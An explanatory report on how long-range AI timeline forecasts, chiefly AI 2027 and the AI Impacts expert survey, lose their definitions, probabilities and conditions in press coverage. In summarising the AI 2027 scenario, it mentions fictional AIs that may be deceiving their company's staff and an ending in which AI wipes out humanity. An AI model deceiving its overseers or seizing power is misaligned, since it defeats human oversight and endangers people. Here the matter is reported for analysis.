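# How long-range AI forecasts reach policymakers and the press, and which assumptions are lost

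## What a long-range AI forecast says and the path it travels

A long-range AI forecast estimates, years or decades ahead, when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. Survey researchers collect such estimates from AI scientists, online platforms pool them from volunteers, and small research groups derive them from mathematical models. Company executives also make them, often in a single sentence. The dates have moved closer in recent years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports the median date on the forecasting platform Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. That date was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026.

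Most people who hear of a long-range AI forecast never see the model or read the report behind it. They hear a date that has passed through summaries, interviews and headlines, and the definition, probabilities and conditions needed to interpret it may have been left out along the way.

### The parts of a forecast

A long-range AI forecast gives a date for a milestone, which is a defined event. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of "AGI" in use, so the term alone is too loose. Forecasters who want a date they can later check have to pick a narrower milestone, and their choice affects the date. Metaculus needs verifiable criteria, and the RAND review argues that this probably makes Metaculus timelines shorter than survey timelines, since a narrower target is easier to reach.

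The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a series of increasingly advanced milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the lowest, the Automated Coder, as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher above it. A company reaches that point, roughly, when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, followed by superintelligence. Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that superintelligence must exceed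 the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median one. Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

All of these concern what an AI can do, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Wide use comes later, and measurable effects on jobs or productivity come later still. Sarma and colleagues recount that the gains from electrification in American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption, though they warn that software spreads faster. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

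The forecaster gives a timeline for the milestone, which is properly a spread of probabilities over dates. Two numbers commonly summarize this spread. The modal year is the most likely year, and the median date is the one by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the two with some care, because they can differ by years.

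### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers. The figures are invented.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6% | 6% |
| Year 2 | 18% | 24% |
| Year 3 | 15% | 39% |
| Year 4 | 11% | 50% |
| Year 5 | 8% | 58% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 17% | 75% |
| Years 11 to 25 | 13% | 88% |
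| Later or never | 12% | |

The mode, or single most likely year, is year 2. The 17% for years 6 to 10 is spread over five years, so it comes to only about 3.4% a year. The median is the end of year 4. Both the mode and the median summarize the table correctly, but anyone who quotes the mode as "the prediction" gives a wait half as long as the median does. The chance of arrival by the end of year 2 is only 24%, so the odds are about three to one against the milestone arriving by the end of its most likely year. The middle half of the probability runs from the start of year 3 to the end of year 10. The forecast has no average date, because part of the last 12% stands for "never".

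AI forecasts often have this lopsided shape, with a hump in the near future and a long tail. One reason, Lifland explained on AXRP, is that spending on chips and the hiring of researchers cannot keep growing at the present rate for long. If the milestone has not arrived by the 2030s, progress should slow, so the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years.

Now add a condition, an "if" on which the forecast depends. Let the figures in the table assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Let a slowdown be 30% likely, and let it cut the chance of arrival by the end of year 4 from 50% to 20%. The unconditional chance by that date is then

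0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 35% + 6% = 41%.

Once a possible slowdown is included, the median falls later than the end of year 4. The figures give the effect of a slowdown for only one date, so they cannot show how much later. A reader who sees "50% by year 4" without the condition will think this is the forecaster's overall estimate, when the forecaster's actual probability for that date is lower than 50%.

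In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for government intervention. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the authors had been assuming that they did not. They announced that their forecasts would now be conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible. Journalists could not have included this condition when reporting the earlier forecasts, because the forecasters had not settled it.

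An omitted constraint is a real limit that a forecast leaves out, such as electricity supply, regulation, war or slow adoption, whereas a condition is written into the forecast as an "if". The AI Futures Project's model, for instance, treats progress in training data as proportional to progress in algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would push the dates back a little. But the model also leaves out AI's help in designing and making computer hardware, which would bring the more advanced milestones closer.

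### Model output and the forecaster's own view

A timelines model is a set of equations with uncertain inputs, such as how much AI currently speeds up programmers. Forecasters can get a date from it by setting every input to its middle value and running the model once. The AI Futures Project calls the result the arrival date with median parameters. Forecasters can also use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their ranges. The median is the middle of the resulting dates.

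The total from median parameters can differ from the median total. Suppose a milestone is two stages away, and each stage independently takes 1, 2 or 6 years with equal probability. The median for each stage is 2 years, so median parameters give a total of 4 years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is 7. For the same reason, the difference between two median dates need not equal the median time between the milestones. In figures from around the start of 2026, Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI were 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but his median for the interval itself was about 1.25 years.

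The group records what it actually believes in a separate "all-things-considered" forecast, which adjusts the model's output for whatever the model gets wrong or leaves out. In January 2026 Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was about a year and a half earlier. In August the model's output was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A reporter who copies a date from the model's website may therefore be quoting a forecast that nobody holds.

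### Forecast, projection, scenario and plan

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability. A projection is what follows if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. In the worked example, the 50% is close to a projection and the 41% is a forecast. The AI Futures Project calls its dates forecasts, but since August they have been closer to projections, because they depend on a pace of development that the group gives no probability for.

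A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* but called their story "one of many possible futures". Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. Choosing the most likely event at each step does not solve this, as Lifland pointed out on AXRP. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the most likely next month will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. Scenario writers therefore include some individually improbable events to get the general character of the future right. Planners also use scenarios to prepare for events they may consider unlikely. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which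 defence staffs prepare for in this way.

Lifland described *AI 2027* as a predictive scenario and the group's next one as at least partly prescriptive, showing the US government acting as its authors hope it would. That next scenario became *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an October 2026 article in the Turkish daily Sözcü, the plan would use global regulation to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Someone who knows only the two titles could easily mistake 2040 for a revised prediction.

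### From the model to the speech

A forecast typically starts as a model or a set of survey answers. Its authors write a report, then a summary and a title, and they give interviews and appear in videos. Journalists write articles, and editors add headlines. An adviser condenses some of this into a briefing, which a minister or legislator turns into a line in a speech. Some forecasts skip steps, and an official may go straight to the report. But each writer usually has less space than the one before, and anyone who works only from the previous version cannot restore what is missing from it.

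A case from November 2026 shows the first steps in detail. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. From this, Lifland and colleagues derived a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI itself, and used several methods to estimate what it implied for the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher. A straight-line extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on how one treats uncertainty in the inputs. Extrapolating the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028. The group's main model, filtered to match the 1.7 times speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. These dates called for caution because, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the main model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at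 under 4%.

"Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" says in its summary that the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The title omits the condition and the probabilities, and it replaces both milestones with an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) then opened with a nearly identical remark from Kokotajlo, "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", with no condition, probability or definition. Most of the loss had therefore happened before any journalist was involved. The magazine did tell its readers that many premises of such arguments remain contested, and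 it reported that OpenAI had found a much smaller speed-up in its own work.

### What can drop out

Even specialists can lose track of how the milestone is defined. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in their summary as machines outperforming humans at every task, but in a later chapter as systems that match an ordinary person in most professions, which is a much lower bar. Language models drafted most of the review, and the RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review also reports that participants' policy recommendations in 2024 wargames varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

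A forecast's spread can be lost when a single year replaces it or when a range is reported without its probabilities. In September 2026 CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* gave the AI Futures Project's estimate as "1 to 10 years". In the invented table such a range would hold 75% of the probability, but a reader of the article can't tell whether the figure was 75%, 50% or 95%. Sometimes the original forecast gives no probability. Anthropic had predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research had to ask in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* what probability the company meant, since only some of its wording ("we expect") sounded like more than 50%.

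The choice of statistic matters as much as whether the writer reports the range. Sözcü's headline, in translation, was "it will start in 2028". According to the article, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029 and expected mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030. The headline appears to have taken the early end of the range for unemployment and left out the unemployment itself.

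Forecasts often lose their conditions as they are repeated, but they don't have to, because a condition can be stated in a few words. Rob Wiblin, introducing the lectures of Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions". This is an estimate of risk rather than of a date, but in either case such a condition makes clear that the number depends partly on what people choose to do.

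The scope of the data is less visible. Many timelines rely on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that the underlying tests favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI handles only much shorter tasks when the work is real and messier. People can disagree about how much this should change the forecast dates, but a reader who hears only the date does not learn about the disagreement.

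A forecast also depends on who made it and when, and it can go out of date within months. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, although the two work on the same model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The November forecast was also never a consensus outside the group. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

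Many summaries never mention the constraints a forecast leaves out, so these tend to be lost first. Sarma and colleagues say in their introduction that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, and that they don't work out the alternative in detail. Someone who reads only the dates will not know that the forecast doesn't account for a financial slump.

After all of this, the invented forecast becomes "AI will replace programmers in two years", although the forecaster gave the underlying event a 24% chance of happening by then, and a lower chance after accounting for a possible slowdown.

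Each kind of evidence on these losses covers a different part of the path. Comparing a forecast with the articles about it shows exactly which words were dropped, but only in the cases someone chose to examine. Counts across many news reports show how common an omission is, but not whether it misled anyone. Experiments can isolate how a missing range or condition affects a reader, though the setting is artificial. What officials said and did is evidence about uptake, which means using a forecast to decide something, to change how policymakers see a problem, or to justify a decision they have already made. It is hard to tell from speeches alone which of these happened. Official inquiries can obtain drafts and question the people who cut the caveats, but the best-documented inquiries concern intelligence and central banking. Climate, energy and flood planning offer decades of experience with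 long-range numbers, enough to see whether governments used them, but applying the lessons to AI requires further argument.

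## AI 2027 compared with the reports about it

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to trace from its source to the newspapers because Kokotajlo and colleagues have published a dated record of their forecasts and, in January 2026, listed what they thought journalists had got wrong. They released the scenario on 3 April 2025. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

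### What the April 2025 text claimed

AI 2027 opens with the prediction, not tied to a particular year, that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. It then presents a scenario as a "best guess" at what that might look like. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates its programmers' work in early 2027 and all of its AI research by the third quarter. Its staff find signs that the AIs may be deceiving them, and the story then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". In one, AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

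AI 2027 stated its uncertainty in several places. On its opening page, it called its task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. A technical supplement gave three forecasts for the superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. Their medians were 2027, 2028 and 2032.

The opening page of AI 2027 did not originally explain what the year in the title stood for. A sentence added on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, says that 2027 was the authors' modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". According to figures the AI Futures Project has since published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so neither thought AGI by the end of 2027 was more likely than not.

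According to the same record, the year in the title came from Kokotajlo's forecast. His median for the arrival of AGI was 2027 from late 2022, through the first draft in January 2024, until January 2025. It moved to 2028 in February, two months before the scenario came out. At publication, 2027 was therefore only the most likely single year, and no longer the year by which he gave AGI even odds. Lifland's median when drafting began was 2038.

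In August 2026, Lifland was still relaxed about the distinction. He told AXRP that the authors had tried to write down what was most likely on the big questions, including timelines, and added that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". The details were less certain. For example, the authors had forced themselves to choose specific goals for the story's AIs, and he recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

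### The New York Times interview

Six weeks after publication, Kokotajlo corrected the date in an interview with The New York Times. Early in the transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), he said the scenario was a best guess and events could go faster or slower, and added, "I'm guessing it would probably be more like 2028 instead of 2027". The headline, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", still used the earlier date.

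The headline contradicts Kokotajlo's own date of 2028, but his wording made the mistake easy. Right after the disclaimer, he returned to the scenario's timeline and said "we predict" that AI would be able to automate software engineering in early 2027. Listeners had to remember that "we predict" now meant "in our story". He also never used the word "median", so they could not tell whether 2028 was his median.

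The headline also left out a dispute about how quickly superintelligence would change the physical economy. Douthat doubted the change would be as fast as Kokotajlo expected, because factories need land and supply chains that remain in human hands. He would bet on five to ten years between designing a robot plumber and mass-producing it. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster, partly because he thought governments would create special economic zones without red tape. His timeline for widespread effects therefore depended on his forecast of government policy as well as of technology.

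### Losses at the source: the graph and the title

In mid-2025 a computational physicist went through the code behind the timelines forecast and published a long critique. The model dated the superhuman coder partly by extending the trend in AI time horizons. In one version of the trend, to which each forecaster gave a probability of roughly 40%, every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings together take

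4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting point. The critic observed that, on this curve, an AI that can do only a nanosecond's work today would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The 10% was therefore one of the most important numbers in the model, but the original version treated it as exactly known. Lifland replied that faster-than-exponential growth was plausible because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. He agreed that the choice of this particular curve was fairly arbitrary.

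Most readers saw a graph, not the code. AI 2027 printed a rising curve of time horizons beside its scenario, and Alexander and Kokotajlo later circulated versions with new AI models plotted against it. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction. The critic could not match it to any version of the model. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve, which was meant only to give a rough sense of the model. He then plotted simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the scenario, and conceded that the graph was not representative of them.

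Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, apologised for the graph, and offered the critic a $500 reward for this and other corrections. He kept the conclusion. An updated model gave median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, and still gave a chance of about 25% to 40% that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

In that reply, Lifland said he had considered adding a prominent warning that the forecast relied on many intuitive choices as well as on measured trends. He hesitated because he believed the forecast was informative and thought the warning might persuade outsiders that it was useless. He admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. His concern had some merit, and it suggests that besides careless or sensationalist editing, caveats can disappear because forecasters are reluctant to include them.

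The title raised a similar problem. Kokotajlo had liked "What 2027 looks like" because his 2021 post, "What 2026 looks like", had held up well. Another candidate, "What superintelligence looks like", had no year in it, but its proposed web address did. When the team's timelines lengthened, some readers urged it to say so more prominently. A team member replied that renaming the scenario might be necessary, but would have significant drawbacks as a way to draw attention to something the team had said from the start. The team kept the name and added the sentence about the modal year.

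### How the forecast came to be "delayed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The post is accurate, but it mentions 2027 and not the earlier median of 2028, which readers needed to work out how far his forecast had moved.

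The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released at the end of December, predicted that full automation of coding would come about three to five years later than in the previous model. A hurried reader could confuse several of the post's dates. It gives 2032 as the new model's prediction for the superhuman coder, late 2030 as the median for the Automated Coder with Lifland's settings, and mid-2032 as Lifland's own median after adjustments.

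It also attributes most of the shift to better modelling, especially a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated, and less of it to new evidence about AI progress. The press reports mostly attributed the shift to AI advancing more slowly than expected, an explanation Kokotajlo's post had encouraged. But correcting a model can change its forecast even if AI progress has not slowed.

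The new model gave no date for human extinction, but all four stories that followed in January 2026 had headlines about the end of humanity or of its inventions. The Guardian's was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

The report in the business magazine Inc differed most from the source. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, humanity goes extinct in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. The April date may have come from the month the scenario was published. Sheridan also reported that the authors were going back on their predictions and that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence in 2034.

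The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful in its text, but its headline is harder to defend. The text described 2027 as the most likely year, attributed extinction to one outcome, and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027. The "last technology" phrase comes from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who told the paper that he did not agree with the project's timeline. He said AI could be the last technology humanity builds if nobody works out how to make it safe. The headline omits that condition and makes the warning appear to belong to the "doom timeline".

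### The three errors in the authors' correction

On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published its correction, which sorts the mistakes into three kinds. The simplest was implying that the authors had been confident about 2027. The project attributed this mistake to the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror, but not to The Independent.

Another error was to compare an old mode with a new median, or with something close to one, which can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't changed. In the invented forecast for AI programmers in the previous section, the mode was year 2 and the median was the end of year 4. If a newspaper reported the mode in January and the median in February, its readers would conclude that the forecaster had moved the date two years later, although no probability had changed. The authors found this error in the Guardian, The Independent, The Washington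 Post and the Daily Mirror. In all four, the new figure was the model's output with median parameters, which is not a true median. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with the medians in Kokotajlo's post.

Finally, the same four papers presented Lifland's results as Kokotajlo's view. The model's website displayed results with Lifland's inputs by default, and the two men's forecasts differed by about four years. This mistake is apparently why Sheridan gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's forecast, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030.

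The table sets like beside like. It follows the authors' convention of treating a bare year as the middle of that year.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years later |
| Dates a newspaper reader saw for superintelligence | 2027, the modal year | 2034, apparently with Lifland's settings | 7 years later |

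The journalists were right that the forecasters had changed their minds considerably. Kokotajlo's median moved by about three and a half years in the twelve months to January 2026, counting from the 2027 median he held before February 2025. The Independent's "about a three-year delay" was therefore close to the truth, although the same sentence described a move from 2027 to 2034, a gap of seven years. The errors in the reports exaggerated a real change and, more seriously, presented a revised probability as a failed prediction.

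The authors accepted some of the blame. They said that comparing the mode with the median was wrong "but tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They acknowledged that others besides these journalists had struggled to work out how the authors' views had changed. They conceded less about the default settings, because the website had stated in its top-left corner that the displayed results were Lifland's, but they still changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

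In the comments on a forum copy of the post, the AI Futures Project reported that it had written to the contact address of every publication about corrections. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any error. A commenter who had handled a similar dispute advised writing directly to the reporters and their editors.

### What happened when other outlets retold the story

Newsrooms in other countries rewrote the Guardian's article, which added another step between the forecast and its readers. Two Romanian outlets are useful to compare because they worked from the same article in the same language.

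Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that other members of the team had later dates in mind. It also translated both halves of Kokotajlo's post, including the statement that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the beginning. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) omitted these qualifications. It reported that Kokotajlo and his team had named 2027 as the year in which AI "will" reach fully autonomous coding, though they had specified that their scenario was only one possibility. It also ended the quotation after the words about things going somewhat slower, which makes the post read as an admission that the date was simply wrong.

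The Croatian site tportal also credited the Guardian, and its article *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* includes the "most likely" qualifier too. Since two separate rewrites contain it, the Guardian's article almost certainly did as well, and HotNews.ro's writer probably cut it. That makes the authors' first complaint against the Guardian look a little severe, because an article that includes the right qualifier has not withheld the information, even if it still leaves an impression of confidence. tportal left the qualifier out of its own headline, which stated that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027.

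Reports that kept one qualifier still got other details wrong. HotNews.ro and tportal say that extinction in the scenario comes by the middle of 2030. Of the two Romanian reports, Antena 3 is more faithful on probabilities, but it puts extinction in "the middle of the 2030s", an error of about five years that takes only a change of word ending in Romanian. Arab48's *خبير ذكاء اصطناعي بارز يؤجل توقعاته حول "نهاية البشرية" بفعل الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Arabic summary, makes the same error and also omits "most likely". It gives the revised date for superintelligence as 2034 "at the earliest", which turns an estimate near the middle of a forecast into a lower limit and implies that superintelligence before 2034 is ruled out. Kokotajlo thought AGI more likely than not by the end of 2030.

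Length alone does not explain the omission of "most likely". Arab48's account is very short and could be expected to leave out more, but HotNews.ro had room for Sam Altman's internal targets and a Brussels researcher's doubts about military planning. A writer who did not know that the mode and the median differed would have had little reason to include the phrase.

These comparisons show which words were lost and roughly where, but not how often this happens, because the authors chose the articles they objected to and nobody has drawn a random sample of the coverage. They also don't show what readers came to believe. *AI 2027* is an unusual forecast, with a story attached and a year in its title, and a survey or a government projection might lose different things. Some of the missing caveats were never on its front page, and some journalists kept the caveats they found, so the losses can't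 be explained simply by journalists removing caveats from a well-labelled forecast.

### The shorter timelines of 2026

In early April 2026, less than three months after the January stories about the delay, the AI Futures Project moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030 and made a similar change to Kokotajlo's. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier. New AI models had performed better than expected on METR's tests, and both men now thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every 5.5 months as they had previously assumed. Kokotajlo had also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a change based on his judgement about the milestone rather than on measured progress.

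According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team found in August that its timelines had become slightly shorter again, and judged that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. A reader who remembered only January's headlines would have thought the timelines were still getting longer.

In the November update, all of the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland and colleagues noted that in August Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also calculated that, if METR's estimates were right, AI was already speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

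The condition matters because the same post calls for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development, so the forecast describes what will happen if that advice is ignored. A reader who gets "2027" without the condition may conclude that the date is fixed and that policy can only prepare for it, which is nearly the opposite of the post's message to policymakers.

The coverage kept the condition only in places. The post's own title and Kokotajlo's remark in Mother Jones had already dropped it. In China, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) included the condition in the body but not in the headline. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published on 19 November by the defence news site Defense One, cites unnamed experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Neither the headline nor the line below it mentions a slowdown. The headline also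 uses a different milestone. The forecast for 2027 was for an AI that can replace human researchers, and superintelligence is a later and much higher milestone in the team's sequence. These few examples suggest that a condition is more likely to be kept in the body of an article than in its headline, as happened with the "most likely" qualifier in January.

The November forecast could lead reporters into the same kind of mistake they made in January. Kokotajlo's earlier date, the end of 2030, was his median for AGI, while the new date, 2027, is for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a lower milestone, so the gap between them doesn't show how far his forecast moved. The conditions differ too, because the authors settled theirs only in August. A fair comparison has to use the same milestone, statistic and condition. Kokotajlo's August and November forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher come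 much closer to that, and between them his expectations moved a year or more earlier in under three months.

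## Expert surveys and job-loss estimates compared with their headlines

The meaning of a survey's results depends on the wording of its questions, which a headline has no room for. Surveys can therefore be misreported, even though their published questions and numerical results ought to make them easier to report accurately than a scenario such as *AI 2027*. Reports of the dates from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, and of a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, show how much can go wrong.

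### Who answered the survey

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the largest round, from October 2023, and the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) appeared in October 2025. The survey team collected the names of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and wrote to 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They offered each person $50, and the response rate was 15%.

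In a comment on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. The paper reports some evidence against this. The invitations described the topic only vaguely, and fewer than 8% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. The paper also compares 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but most such traits had no significant link to the forecasts. This comparison can't rule out a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents with the same traits, so the response rate is worth reporting. The wording of the questions had much larger effects on the forecasts.

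### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

The researchers asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. In both cases, the researchers told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

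| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Instruction about adoption | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | "Think feasibility, not adoption" |
| Assumes no major disruption to science | Yes | No |
| Earlier questions in the same block | None on occupations | Dates for four named occupations and for one of the last to go |
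| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |

According to the results quoted in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants were asked for the HLMI date and others for the full automation date. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have been much alike, and the 69-year gap must come mainly from the difference between the questions.

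The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation of labor is strange, because if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would remain beyond them. The gap appears in more than one year's survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers that gave an even chance of full automation within 122 years, about 77 years later than for HLMI.

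Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. Only the HLMI question included the condition that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who expected a disruption may have given later dates for full automation. The order of the questions may matter more. Before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make someone more cautious than thinking about "tasks" in general. The combined forecast for AI researchers alone was already later than the one for HLMI, so the gap appeared before respondents reached the question about all occupations.

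How the answers are combined also affects the dates. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by one year, 50% by another and 90% by a third. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. That year can differ from the year by which half of the respondents think HLMI is more likely than not. If three people put the chance of HLMI by some year at 100%, 40% and 10%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think it less likely than not.

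Very late answers can delay the 50% date considerably. The researchers entered "never" as 100 million years. If, hypothetically, 40% of a group thought full automation would effectively never happen, the other 60% would have to be 83% sure, on average, before the combined chance reached 50%. This may partly explain why the two forecasts are only 10 years apart at the 10% level but 69 years apart at the 50% level. Tom Adamczewski has since reworked the data, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced his report and open-source code that lets others try different methods.

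### Asking for years or for probabilities

The questions about each milestone also came in two formats. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half saw fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone within each. Respondents who estimated years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, or about 2040. Those who estimated probabilities put it 34 years away, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight.

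The same effect had appeared in 2016 and 2022, and nobody knows which format gives the more accurate forecast. The 17-year difference is larger than the best-known change in the survey's results, the HLMI date's 13-year move from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That change is still real, because both surveys mixed the formats in the same way, and even the 34-year answer was shorter than the earlier survey's combined 37 years. But a survey that used only one format could give a date more than a decade away from 2047 even if nobody had changed their mind.

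The forecasts for smaller milestones moved much less. On average, forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier. Compared with 2016, the forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. "Researchers now expect AI sooner" fairly summarizes the HLMI results, but not the whole survey.

### What the 5% means

The survey's other famous number is a median probability of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 5% is therefore conditional on HLMI, is not tied to a date, and covers both extinction and comparable outcomes.

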